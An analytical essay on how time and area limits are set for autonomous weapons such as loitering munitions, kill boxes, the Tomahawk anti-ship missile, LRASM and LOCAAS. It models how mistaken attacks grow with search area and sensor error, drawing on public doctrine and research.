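# Loiter endurance, sensor range and the limits on autonomous weapons in time and area

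## How attacks are authorised in advance, and why longer flight presses on the limits

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, and many governments use this definition. The examples in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) include mines, warships' close-in guns that shoot down approaching missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which fly over an area waiting or searching for a target and destroy themselves in the attack.

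In all these weapons, a sensor picks up heat, shape, movement or a radio signal, the electronics compare it with a stored description of a target, and a match triggers the strike. The person who launched the weapon therefore does not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. That person can only set limits beforehand on the period, the area and the types of target, which together make up the engagement window.

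The time and area authorised for an attack were easy to keep small when weapons flew for minutes, but some now fly for hours. If commanders widen these limits whenever a weapon can stay up longer or sense further, and never narrow them again, the limits may come to reflect little more than what the weapon is technically capable of.

The law gives commanders a reason to resist pressure to loosen the limits. As the ICRC reads international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, commanders activating a weapon must judge every strike it might make across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. (Lawyers still disagree about whether one long flight counts as one attack.) A commander who activates a weapon for an hour at dawn has to consider who uses the road at that time, while nine hours of activity could also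 take in the school run, the market and the ambulance that comes to the first strike. Limits are only a partial remedy for unpredictability. A 2019 working paper for the CCW GGE, the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva, suggests that limits on task, time and area might reduce it "to some extent", and adds that machine-learning software brings an unpredictability of its own.

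According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them. The ICRC also sees use expanding to more kinds of target and more situations, with loitering munitions as an example. Because it campaigns for a treaty to restrict these weapons, its account of mostly narrow current use is stronger evidence than its warning about expansion.

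### The kill box

Well before diplomats began to argue about autonomy, armed forces were authorising attacks on targets nobody had yet found. One American procedure for this is the kill box, which is meant to speed up attacks. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) defines it as a block of ground and the air above it in which forces may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up, and without a controller directing each attack.

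The joint force commander gives the commanders of the land, sea, air and special operations components the authority to set up boxes. A component commander first consults the superior, subordinate and neighbouring commanders whom a box affects, then publishes its type, when it takes effect and how long it lasts.

The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Employment* (2009), which the services have since replaced, gives sizes and timings for kill boxes. Planners normally take a box from a standard grid, with squares about 44, 22 or 7.5 km on a side (roughly 1,900, 480 or 56 square kilometres). They can also draw a box along terrain features or as a circle around a point.

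The request form includes the date and time the box takes effect, and the date and time, or the event, that will cancel it. Planners can also prepare a box "on order", with no start time, and activate it when something happens, such as the target appearing. An established box is open, so forces may fire into it without further coordination until someone closes or cancels it. A commander may close only part of it, for instance where troops need close air support. Cancelling ends the box, and a commander who then wants more fire may have to request a new measure.

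The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that a kill box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area", and that the rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom a military may use force, still apply. Under the 2009 procedure, the box set the area and time for attacks, but crews got their authority to attack from separate mission orders. They still had to identify the target positively and estimate the harm to civilians, so much of the judgement about what to hit remained with them.

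That arrangement depends on people talking to each other. The Air Land Sea Application Center expected commanders to control aircraft in a box mainly by voice, with one aircrew, normally the first to arrive, coordinating the others. Meanwhile, planners kept checking that the targets still mattered and their locations were still correct, and could move, resize or cancel the box accordingly.

Most of these controls are lost when the weapon in the same box is an autonomous munition beyond radio contact. The commander can close the box on the map and warn friendly pilots, but the munition goes on searching. If a patrol strays in and headquarters draws a no-fire area around it, the munition never receives the change. There is no crew to take a second look at a vehicle, so identification depends on the target description. The end of the window also has to be loaded before launch, as a clock time,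 a boundary or a fuel state, because nobody can send or change it later. Everyone else has to keep clear until the munition can no longer strike.

According to Armada International's *Weapons That Watch and Wait*, a survey in the defence trade press, loitering munitions have to work under jamming and without satellite navigation, and users may program them to fly around a defined search area on their own. The survey counts it as an advantage that operators can call off an attack right up to the final strike, but they cannot do so without a radio link.

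### How much ground one flight covers

The ground that a weapon can search in one flight, its swept area, is roughly

swept area = sensor width × speed × search time

At 100 km/h, a munition whose sensor covers a strip 1 km wide searches 100 km² in one hour. At the same speed, a munition with a strip 3 km wide searches 2,700 km² in nine hours. That is 27 times the area, because the increases in width and time multiply. The search area grows from a little less than two of the smallest standard kill boxes to more than the largest one. Search time here means loiter endurance, the time the weapon can spend over the area where it may attack, excluding the time it takes to get there.

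The formula gives an upper limit on how much new ground the weapon can search, because real search patterns overlap. If the authorised area stays the same, a weapon with more endurance searches the same ground again. In a box 22 km on a side, searching 2,700 km² means covering the whole box between five and six times. This is useful against a radar whose crew keeps switching it off, or a launcher that leaves its shelter for ten minutes. But the people and vehicles below may change between passes, so a commander can take on more uncertainty even when the area stays the same. If the area also grows, so does the expected number of mistaken attacks.

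Weapons already differ widely in how long they can fly. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons for attacking air-defence sites. The HARM, a homing missile, has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation, including the flight to the target. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for two and a half hours, more than thirty times as long. Armada International sorts loitering munitions into small ones that loiter for 15 to 45 minutes, larger ones that loiter for perhaps one to three hours, and a top class that loiters for six to twelve hours.

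### Why commanders might widen the window, and why they might not

If a munition can search for nine hours but has permission to search for only one, the other eight look like a waste of money. Most loitering munitions are single-use, so the weapon may also be lost if it finds nothing within the hour. An officer in that position has an obvious reason to ask for a longer window next time.

A long transit makes it hard to set in advance when the time limit should start. If the search area is 200 km from the launcher, a munition flying at 100 km/h arrives after two hours. A 20 km/h tailwind cuts that to an hour and forty minutes, and a 20 km/h headwind extends it to two and a half hours. A window that opens and closes at fixed times has to allow for that fifty-minute difference, or the munition may arrive outside it. The planner can instead start the time limit when the munition crosses the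 boundary of the area, much as an event brings an on-order kill box into force. But if the munition is then out of contact, nobody at headquarters knows exactly when it will stop.

Targets also move. A vehicle that can drive at 30 km/h, last seen an hour ago, may be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 km². After two hours the circle covers about 11,300 km². Roads and terrain reduce these figures considerably. But the possible area still grows with the square of the elapsed time, while the swept area grows only in proportion to it, so a commander cannot keep up just by searching for longer. Planners respond to this problem. The Air Land Sea Application Center says kill boxes are particularly useful against mobile targets and those whose locations are imprecise or unknown. Armada International says users launch most missiles only where enemy activity is under way, but may launch an autonomous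 loitering munition at an area where such activity is only probable.

Competition with rivals is the most conjectural of the pressures. A commander who believes that the enemy lets its munitions search for targets for nine hours may see a one-hour limit as a handicap. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 types of loitering munition that at least 16 states had acquired. Many potential rivals therefore have these weapons, but that doesn't show that they have loosened the rules for using them.

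The first pressure in the other direction is an army's concern for its own people. Under the 2009 procedure, a kill box should ideally contain no friendly ground troops. If some have to be there, the commander must draw no-fire areas around them or cancel the box. The area and time an army gives the weapon are therefore largely closed to its own soldiers.

Aircraft not assigned to an active box must also stay out of it unless they coordinate first. A "blue" box is for air attack only, so artillery shells may not pass through it. A "purple" box allows artillery fire by keeping aircraft above a set altitude. The Air Land Sea Application Center warned that a box can stop artillery from reaching targets beyond it. Closing a 44 km square for nine hours would disrupt a busy army far more than closing a 7.5 km square for one hour. This pressure to keep boxes small and brief is probably strongest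 near a moving front under crowded skies, and weaker deep in enemy territory or over open sea, where there may be hardly anyone to get in the way.

The high price of a munition makes unused endurance look wasteful, but it also makes users careful. To avoid using an expensive weapon on a decoy or a burnt-out lorry, the natural precaution is to wait for better information and then search a smaller area. The most expensive types may also be worth recovering, usually by parachute, as Armada International points out, and if a weapon is recovered, only some fuel has been wasted. As munitions get cheaper, users have less reason for this restraint.

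Longer flight can increase human control. Bode and Watts, drawing on earlier work by Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, observe that a munition that stays in the air longer gives soldiers more time to decide when and what to strike. Time spent circling while an officer checks the picture does not lengthen the autonomous phase, the part of the flight in which the machine may choose and attack a target itself. Makers advertise most existing loitering munitions as needing an operator's approval for each strike. Bode and Watts argue, however, that greater range in time and space has made it harder to foresee where, when and against whom these weapons use force, and that human control may become more nominal than meaningful. Approval also depends on a radio link, and Brookings notes that requiring it makes the weapons less useful where the enemy has cut communications, which is where they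 would otherwise be most useful.

### Three claims inside the ratchet

A ratchet, in this context, is a process in which the bounds widen when capability grows and do not narrow again. Someone who predicts one is making three separate claims:

1. The technical ceiling rises: weapons can search for longer and over more ground.
2. The windows that commanders actually authorise rise with it.
3. The process ends in open-ended autonomy, meaning authority to attack with no effective limit of time or area other than the machine's own fuel and range.

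The first claim is the easiest to check, because makers publish endurance and range. Loiter endurance is still different from total flight time, and both are different from the length of the autonomous phase. CNAS (2021), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes how the US military added autonomy to the engagement functions of its munitions and weapon systems as technology improved. This supports the first claim and shows that the military used the new capability. It does not establish the second claim, because a missile can become much more autonomous without flying any longer.

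Evidence on the second claim is mostly indirect, because armed forces keep most of their rules of engagement secret. Even the current kill box manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution. Bode and Watts warn that open sources reveal little about the rules under which armies operate loitering munitions. The available evidence consists of published doctrine and policy, the time and place of known strikes, wreckage, officials' statements and makers' brochures, all of which can mislead. A brochure describes what a weapon can do, so it supports only the first claim. A strike far behind the front shows that the weapon flew a long way, but not how long, if at all, it was free to choose a target.

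Wider windows alone would not establish the third claim, because windows could widen for years and then level off once another hour of search is worth less to a commander than the use of the ground and the airspace. If an army or a treaty shortened the permitted time while the technology kept improving, that would be strong evidence against a ratchet. Evidence for a ratchet would be a weapon that could operate under a tighter limit, but whose users let it search until the fuel runs out.

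## The Tomahawk anti-ship missile: a weapon whose range outran knowledge of its target

From 1982 to 1994 the US Navy had the Tomahawk anti-ship missile (TASM), which could fly beyond the horizon, search a stretch of sea by itself and attack a ship it found there. In *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2018) calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon, a distinction that went unnoticed at the time.

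Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, then the head of the Navy, started the programme in the early 1970s. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, he wanted a long-range missile small enough to fit a submarine's torpedo tube, and a new turbofan engine made that possible. The Navy first installed the missile on the destroyer *Merrill* in October 1982, then on the battleship *New Jersey* in March 1983. Submarines also began carrying it in 1983. The missile had a 1,000-pound warhead and flew at about three quarters of the speed of sound.

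*Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a February 1981 report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, put the range of the Tomahawk anti-ship missile (TASM) at about 250 nautical miles (460 km). The Navy's Harpoon anti-ship missile had a range of about 60 nautical miles. At roughly 500 knots (nautical miles per hour), a TASM needed half an hour to cover its full range.

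For most of that half hour the missile flew towards the place where the launch crew expected the target to be. Some distance short of it, according to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile began to weave in a serpentine pattern. It listened for enemy radar signals and used its own radar, much like the Harpoon's, to lock on to a ship. The autonomous phase was therefore only the last part of the flight, but the transit mattered because the target kept moving while the missile was on its way.

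### How information ages in flight

A ship steaming at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position after 30 minutes. That is a circle of about 707 square nautical miles, or 2,400 km², which is larger than the biggest standard kill box. In general,

possible area = π × (ship speed × age of the information)²

The age of the information on arrival is the age of the sighting at launch plus the missile's flight time, and flight time is range divided by missile speed. If the sighting is fresh, doubling the range doubles the flight time and quadruples the area. These figures assume a 30-knot ship and a 500-knot missile:

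| Shot | Age of information on arrival | Radius (nautical miles) | Possible area (square nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 nautical miles, fresh sighting | 7 minutes | 3.6 | 41 |
| 250 nautical miles, fresh sighting | 30 minutes | 15 | 707 |
| 500 nautical miles, fresh sighting | 1 hour | 30 | 2,827 |
| 250 nautical miles, sighting one hour old | 1 hour 30 minutes | 45 | 6,362 |

If a commander limits the missile's search to 707 square nautical miles, that area covers everywhere the ship could have reached when the range is 250 miles, but only a quarter of it when the range is 500. If the ship is equally likely to be anywhere within its reach, three in four missiles fired from 500 miles will miss it, and some of those may find somebody else's ship. To keep the same chance of finding the target, the commander has to authorise four times the area, even though nobody wanted to give the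 weapon more discretion.

The circle is a worst case, because ships seldom change course at random. If planners know a ship's heading to within 30 degrees either side, the missile needs to search only a sixth of the circle, or about 118 square nautical miles for a half-hour flight. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2020), the Navy's computers projected each ship's track between sightings from its estimated course and speed. But a warship whose crew suspects an attack is likely to turn, and the estimate then sends the missile to the wrong area.

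A delay in reporting a target's position could add more uncertainty than a long missile flight. Naval Gazing reports that the delay between sensor and firing ship fell from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than an hour in the system the Navy put into service. If a sighting is an hour old, increasing the range of the shot from 60 to 250 miles less than doubles the area where the target could be, from about 3,550 to 6,360 square nautical miles. The same increase multiplies the area by 17 when the sighting is fresh. Better surveillance shrinks the area at every range and leaves flight time as the main source of the remaining uncertainty.

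The TASM could not receive updates in flight. If it had been able to learn the ship's position five minutes before arriving, the circle of possible ship positions would have shrunk to about 20 square nautical miles, however far the missile had flown.

### What commanders feared

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the TASM in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The missile outranged its ship's sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first. Unless that aircraft stayed to watch, the crew could not be confident that its report would still be accurate when the missile arrived. The missile could search for a ship that had moved, but it could not reliably tell an enemy warship from a merchant vessel in its path. That risk might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but approval to fire was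 unlikely in any lesser conflict.

McGrath was recalling events decades old, but others had the same worry while the missile was in service. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) asked whether the Navy had spent millions on a missile it could not use at sea, and whether a crew could know if friendly or neutral ships were close to the target. According to Naval Gazing, planners tried to choose flight paths on which the missile would detect its target and no innocent merchant ship. Another writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1992) observed that nobody can recall a cruise missile in flight, and that it has no pilot whose judgement could refine the targeting.

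McGrath also worried about wasting missiles, which cost money and which the ship might need for another fight the next day. Even with a weapon that could search for itself, McGrath wanted to know that there was a target to find.

According to Scharre, the Navy never fired a TASM at an enemy, and the Tomahawk family's combat record is consistent with that. The first Tomahawk launched in combat was a land-attack missile, fired at Baghdad on 17 January 1991. Hatch, Luber and Walker's *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* also dates the first operational use of any Tomahawk to that month. The Naval Institute's history lists only land targets for later Tomahawk strikes up to the TASM's withdrawal.

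### Why the Navy withdrew it

Poor targeting data is the best-documented explanation. According to the Naval Institute's history, the fleet at the time could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away. GAO had warned of this before the missile entered service. Navy tests and exercises in 1978 had shown that the fleet's ability to find, classify and target ships beyond the horizon was "seriously limited", and identification was among the weakest parts. Ships and submarines were not equipped to target at that distance alone, so they had to combine their sensors with remote ones or borrow scarce aircraft.

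This explains the reluctance to fire the missile, but not why the Navy retired it when it did. The Navy knew about the problem in 1981 and kept the missile until 1994, while the delays in its data were shrinking. The Navy also caused some of the difficulty itself. According to the Naval Submarine League, everyone seems to have recognised that surveillance satellites could help target the TASM, but factions within the Navy resisted the idea "for programmatic reasons".

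Distrust is hard to separate from the lack of data. McGrath objected to this weapon's performance, because the missile could not tell ships apart and its information would be out of date. Nothing in the account suggests that McGrath objected in principle to letting a machine choose a target, and McGrath would have accepted the risk in a large enough war.

GAO put the programme cost per missile at about $4.4 million, five times the Harpoon's $886,000. By 1994 the Navy had already spent that money and could not recover it by scrapping finished missiles, but it could still reuse the missile bodies and free launch tubes for land-attack missiles. Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM* records that the Navy converted its anti-ship missiles to the land-attack version, which had proved useful in the 1991 war against Iraq, when the Navy launched 297 of them.

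The end of the Cold War probably explains the timing best, because it removed the only situation in which McGrath thought a commander would get permission to fire. The case for the missile was already weak. In 1981, GAO complained that nobody had officially approved the need for it and judged the threat "relatively low". The Navy probably dropped the TASM because poor target identification made it nearly unusable outside a war with the Soviet Union, and that war no longer seemed likely. This is an inference from the order of events, since none of these accounts cites the Navy's reasons for the decision.

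### The return to long range

The Navy was left with the Harpoon, whose range Scharre gives as 67 nautical miles. In 2008 the US Pacific Fleet urgently requested a longer-range weapon, which led to the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), an air-launched missile built by Lockheed Martin. Bomber units began receiving it in 2019, a quarter of a century after the Navy withdrew the TASM.

*Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes the flight. The missile flies by satellite navigation to an initial point, then uses its own sensors to locate, identify and steer into the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in an early test, a B-1B bomber sent the missile target updates by data link. The missile then switched to autonomous guidance, found and verified the target, and hit it.

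In a Lockheed Martin video that Scharre analyses, a satellite finds a group of enemy ships, and a sailor launches missiles at one cruiser in the group. On the way, the missiles lose contact with their operators and detour around two unexpected threats. As they approach, one missile's sensors detect five objects. The missile narrows the area where the cruiser could be until only three of the objects remain inside it, compares each with its stored data, and selects one. It checks again just before impact.

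Scharre classes LRASM as semi-autonomous on the evidence of a manufacturer's video, because a person has chosen the ship and the missile only has to find it again. *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, from NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft and their weapons, also refers to "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms". Lockheed Martin called the missile "autonomous" until a *New York Times* article in November 2014, then "semiautonomous", and later dropped both words. The company said on its website that the missile destroys a "predefined target", which Scharre points out could mean one chosen ship or a whole class of ships. Scharre relies on the video to decide which is meant, but a manufacturer's video is weak evidence of how crews will use a weapon, particularly when the company is under criticism.

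The sources do not give the size of the area LRASM may search, how long it may search, how closely a ship has to match, or what the missile does if nothing matches. Its range is also uncertain. Scharre gives up to 500 nautical miles, while StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) gives nearly 400 km (about 215 nautical miles). If the missile flies that far at 500 knots after a fresh sighting, the ship could be anywhere within 2,827 square nautical miles using the first figure, or about 530 using the second.

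Published tests also have not shown how well the missile picks out one ship in crowded water. The Navy fielded version 1.1 in November 2023, before dedicated operational testing began in July 2024. In a March 2024 test, aircraft launched four missiles at a moving target. DOT&E found that the missile could hit its target in benign conditions, but the office had too little data to judge how effective the missile would be in combat. It expected to finish its assessment in the 2025 financial year. In June 2026, The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026), citing the office's report, still described version 1.1 as undergoing operational testing.

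The next version, C-3, combines greater range with a communication link that works beyond the horizon and a larger library of target descriptions. When asked what a future missile most needed, McGrath had chosen a data link over more autonomy. After repeated delays, the Navy planned to field C-3 by autumn 2026, according to Everstine's *U.S. Navy Plans AGM-158C-3, AARGM-ER Fielding In Fall 2026*. The anti-ship Tomahawk is also returning. In December 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense listed conversion kits for a Maritime Strike Tomahawk as an active purchase. The kits are for the Tactical Tomahawk, which already has a two-way satellite link that lets operators retarget it in flight.

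Meanwhile LRASM is coming into wider use. A B-2 bomber fired one during an exercise in the Philippine Sea on 27 June 2026 (Naval News, 2026, *U.S. Pacific Air Forces Flex B-2 Stealth Bomber LRASM Capability*). Australia declared its own missiles ready for initial operations that September (Luck, 2026, *Australian Air Force Declares IOC For LRASM, JASSM*), and by early December the US Navy had received its 500th (Δημητράτος, 2026, *Τον 500ό αντιπλοϊκό πύραυλο μεγάλης εμβέλειας παρέλαβε το πολεμικό ναυτικό των ΗΠΑ*). A planned contract would cover up to 11,200 missiles over five to seven years, including a closely related land-attack type (Naval News, *LRASM and JASSM Production to Triple Under New US Air Force Contract*). Stocks on that scale would weaken McGrath's argument for saving missiles.

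### Whether the return is a ratchet

The withdrawal is evidence against a strict ratchet, in which the permitted search only ever grows. The Navy had a missile that could search a wide area but rarely if ever expected to authorise its use short of all-out war. It then went back to a much shorter-ranged missile for 25 years, even as sensors and computers improved. A rule that shortened the permitted search would be stronger evidence, because the Navy gave up a weapon it found nearly useless.

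LRASM is mixed evidence for the claim that authority widens with capability. On the public account, its target limit is tighter than the TASM's, which counts against the claim. A person picks the particular ship for LRASM, whereas crews could launch the TASM at places where Soviet ships might be. But the limit on area may well have loosened. If the 500-mile figure is right, a missile out of contact has to search about four times as much sea as the TASM did at full range. NAVAIR also advertises that LRASM can work from less precise information about the target and with less help from surveillance aircraft and data links, which in practice means starting with a larger area to search.

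The TASM's inability to tell ships apart limited its use, and engineers have worked on that problem ever since. If commanders come to trust LRASM to recognise a particular cruiser among several ships, they may also come to trust it to attack any cruiser of the same class. That change might need only new software. Bahtic (2026), in *BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM*, reports that the maker of the missile's radio-frequency sensor has already improved it through software alone. Outsiders would probably not notice an update that widened the choice of targets. The clearest sign of such a shift would be crews launching LRASM into an area without first choosing a ship, and neither Scharre nor the Navy describes it being used that way.

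## An American munition built to search wide areas: how mistaken attacks grow with the area searched

In the 1990s the US Air Force began work on the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a wide-area search munition that would do over land roughly what the TASM did at sea. It would search an assigned area with its own sensor and attack whatever its software classified as a target. While a missile over open sea may encounter a few ships, a munition over land may encounter hundreds of lorries, tractors, sheds and wrecks, and its software has to classify nearly all of them correctly.

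The idea came from the failed hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers in the 1991 war. Crews drove the launchers out of hiding, fired and left. A 2007 history of guided weapons from CSBA, a Washington think tank, records that aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, but researchers could not afterwards confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed even one. Marzolf writes in *Time Critical Targeting*, an Air University study, that a launcher could drive off within five minutes of firing. After fifteen minutes at 20 miles per hour, it could be anywhere in 79 square miles (about 200 km²), so a munition that took no new orders in flight would have to search for it.

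### The munition and its tests

LOCAAS was 31 inches (79 cm) long and weighed 85 pounds (39 kg). A small turbojet powered it at about 200 miles per hour for half an hour. In the mission Marzolf describes, an aircraft releases it 50 miles from the target area. It takes 15 minutes to get there and then has 15 minutes to search about 25 square miles (65 km²) autonomously, which implies a sensor strip roughly 800 metres wide. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself.

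Published figures for the search area vary. An Air Force briefing slide kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) sets a goal of 50 km² per munition, slightly less than the smallest standard kill box. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) gives 62 square miles (160 km²) and adds that LOCAAS could search more ground when the target area was closer, because it arrived with more fuel.

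The seeker was a laser radar that swept the ground and built a three-dimensional image from the reflections. Software picked out possible targets and compared their shapes with stored templates. If one matched, the munition dived and set its warhead to produce fragments, a slug or a long rod, depending on the target's armour. Laser light does not get through foliage well, so a vehicle under trees was hard to recognise. Marzolf also considered look-alikes a problem, since many natural objects resemble vehicles in a laser image, especially in cluttered terrain.

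Early flights used an unpowered glider. Warwick reported in Flightglobal that in the last one, a light aircraft released the glider about a mile out, and it picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tanks. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Powered Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (P-LOCAAS)* (1998) then invited bids for a version with an engine, at a target price of $33,000 each. Lockheed Martin won a contract of about $33 million that December, according to FAS.

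The laboratory planned for contractors to test the seeker on towers and aircraft, varying the weather, terrain, cover, enemy countermeasures and the position of the target's moving parts. The equipment had to be able to fly at bases in Florida, Michigan and Nevada. The government could hold back half of the test data, probably to check the software on scenes its designers had never seen. The required performance was in a classified annex, so the public does not know how many mistakes the Air Force was prepared to accept.

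### From one wrong vehicle to a rate per square kilometre

The mathematics, unlike the test standards, is public. David Jacques, an Air Force officer who had managed a demonstration programme for a munition of this kind, set it out in a conference paper. The analysis by Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, starts with objects that are not targets but could fool the software because they have a similar size or shape. If there are d of them per square kilometre, and the software mistakes each for a target with probability p, the mistaken-attack rate is

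a = d × p

This rate is the expected number of attacks on wrong objects per square kilometre searched. A rate of 0.001 could mean one confusable object per square kilometre and one error in 1,000 looks, or ten objects per square kilometre and one error in 10,000. The software determines p, while d depends on the place and time of the search. Jacques contrasts a search for a Scud launcher in the desert with a search for a command van around a highway intersection, where the same munition would have a much higher rate.

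To get from the rate to a risk, imagine cutting the search area into many tiny patches. The chance of an error in each patch is a times its size. If the wrong objects lie at random and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through every patch without an error is exp(−aA), where A is the total area. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − exp(−aA)

With a = 0.001 per km², the chance of at least one error is about 9.5% over 100 km², the area covered by the narrow sensor in one hour in the earlier comparison, and about 93% over 2,700 km², the area covered by the wide sensor in nine hours. The expected number of errors rises from 0.1 to 2.7.

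Because the risk depends only on the product of a and A, a must fall by a factor of 27 to keep the risk constant when the area grows 27-fold. A commander usually cannot reduce the number of tractors, so p has to fall 27-fold, for instance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 27,000. A lower p also takes more testing to prove. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent encounters with wrong objects without an error, and for 1 in 27,000 they need about 81,000.

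### When the first attack ends the search

LOCAAS had one warhead and died using it. An attack on a real target therefore prevents any later mistake, and a mistaken attack means that the munition never reaches the real target. Jacques works out the case of a single target that is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. The chance that the munition gets to it without first attacking something else is

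(1 − exp(−aA)) / (aA)

The chance of an attack on the real target is this probability multiplied by the chance that the software recognises the target when it is in view. The table assumes a = 0.001 per km² and software that recognises four out of five real targets. In the cases the table leaves out, the munition attacks nothing.

| Area searched | Mistaken attack if no real target is present | Mistaken attack if one real target is present | Attack on the real target, if present |
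|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | 4.9% | 2.9% | 78% |
| 100 km² | 9.5% | 5.8% | 76% |
| 160 km² | 15% | 9.0% | 74% |
| 2,700 km² | 93% | 71% | 28% |

Having a real target in the area lowers the risk of a mistake, but over 2,700 km² the munition is still two and a half times as likely to hit a wrong object as the right one. Attackers therefore have a selfish reason to care about mistakes. Jacques reports that earlier analyses found the mistaken-attack rate was the most important factor in whether such munitions succeed.

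When targets are plentiful, at one per 10 km², a munition with the same software almost always meets a real target first, and the chance of a mistaken attack never exceeds about 1.2%, however large the area. A wide search is therefore much safer over a massed tank force than over a desert with one launcher in it. But commanders have most reason to want a wide search when targets are scarce and hidden, and LOCAAS was built to find such targets.

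Dividing a search area among more munitions can increase the number of mistaken attacks. If 27 munitions each search a separate 100 km² with no real targets in it, they will make between two and three mistaken attacks on average. A single munition searching all 2,700 km² can make only one, because it has only one warhead, but a reusable drone carrying several weapons could make more. Limits on each weapon's endurance therefore do little to contain the total harm unless someone also limits how many weapons an army launches.

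### What a stricter match costs

Requiring a closer match before the munition attacks reduces p. Marzolf considered a template that required an exact match, but objected that the munition would then seldom find anything to kill, even when it flew over valid targets. A real launcher may have mud on it, a net over it or its missile half raised, any of which will keep it from matching a strict template.

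Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) quantify this trade-off in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*. In their model, the odds that the software accepts a wrong object are a fixed fraction of the odds that it accepts a real target. The fraction depends on how good the sensor is, and in their examples it is one hundredth. If the software recognises 80% of real targets, the odds of accepting a real target are 4 to 1, so the odds of accepting a wrong object are 0.04 to 1, a probability of about 3.8%.

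The commander can keep the risk of a mistake constant over the larger area by cutting that 3.8% by a factor of 27, to about 0.14%. With the same sensor, the munition then recognises only about 12% of the real targets it sees, down from 80%. To keep recognising 80% of them, the sensor would have to be about 28 times better on this measure.

Smaller adjustments towards caution can prevent many mistaken attacks while giving up few successful ones. In one example from Kish and colleagues, a munition looks for a single target in an area expected to contain 25 objects it could confuse with the target. The setting that gives the best chance of hitting the target succeeds 53.5% of the time and hits a wrong object 31.8% of the time. If the planner caps the chance of a mistaken attack at 20%, the success rate drops to 48.3%. This avoids more than a third of the mistakes and gives up about a tenth of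 the successes.

The same paper also considers changing the threshold during the flight. Without a cap on mistakes, the best strategy is to start with a strict threshold and steadily relax it. Near the end, the munition should treat every object it meets as a target, because an unused munition has no value once its time runs out. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. It reflects a commander's reluctance to waste a single-use weapon, and it puts most of the danger in the last minutes of the window. The tactic brings little benefit in their example, where a varying threshold does at most 3.4% better than a constant one. With a cap on mistakes, the best threshold stays almost constant throughout.

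Their most useful result for setting limits concerns a target whose position is roughly known. The munition spirals outwards from the best estimate, to a distance ten times the standard deviation of the error in that estimate. The area beyond three standard deviations makes up 91% of that circle and contains 91% of the wrong objects, but has about a 1% chance of containing the target. With a constant threshold and a 20% cap on mistakes, the software has to be so strict that the munition hits the target less than 6% of the time. If the threshold can vary, the best plan is to switch the sensor off partway out. So in this case a commander who only wanted to destroy the target, within a tolerable risk of error, would stop the search well before the edge of the area the munition could reach.

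### Whether better sensors justify wider windows

If the software makes 27 times fewer mistakes, a commander can search 27 times the area at the same risk. Some evidence supports this argument. Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and people made most of those misidentifications. Software that recognises vehicles better than tired soldiers could save lives.

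A pilot typically examines a few objects that somebody has already reported as suspicious, while a searching munition examines everything in its path. If the munition's software makes half as many mistakes per vehicle as a pilot but examines fifty times as many vehicles, it will make 25 times as many mistaken attacks. Even where the software would make fewer mistaken attacks than a pilot, the number will not fall further if commanders use every gain in accuracy to search a larger area.

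It also assumes that someone knows d, the density of false targets. Kish and colleagues propose to take it from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle, the list of its units and equipment. In *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a 2007 thesis from the same institute, Rosario similarly expects "readily available battlespace intelligence" to supply it. An order of battle may help to predict decoys and wrecks, but it does not include farm lorries or buses, whose numbers change with the harvest and the time of day.

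A single average rate can also be badly misleading when the window covers different kinds of ground. A window of 2,700 km² might contain 2,600 km² of desert, with a rate of 0.0001 mistakes per km², and 100 km² on the edge of a town, with a rate of 0.01. The town makes up less than 4% of the area but accounts for 79% of the expected mistakes. The chance of at least one mistake is 72% with the town included and 23% without it. Excluding the town helps more than improving the sensor enough to cut the rate to a third everywhere, which would lower the chance only to about 34%. A larger window is more likely to include a place like the town, or terrain the designers never tested.

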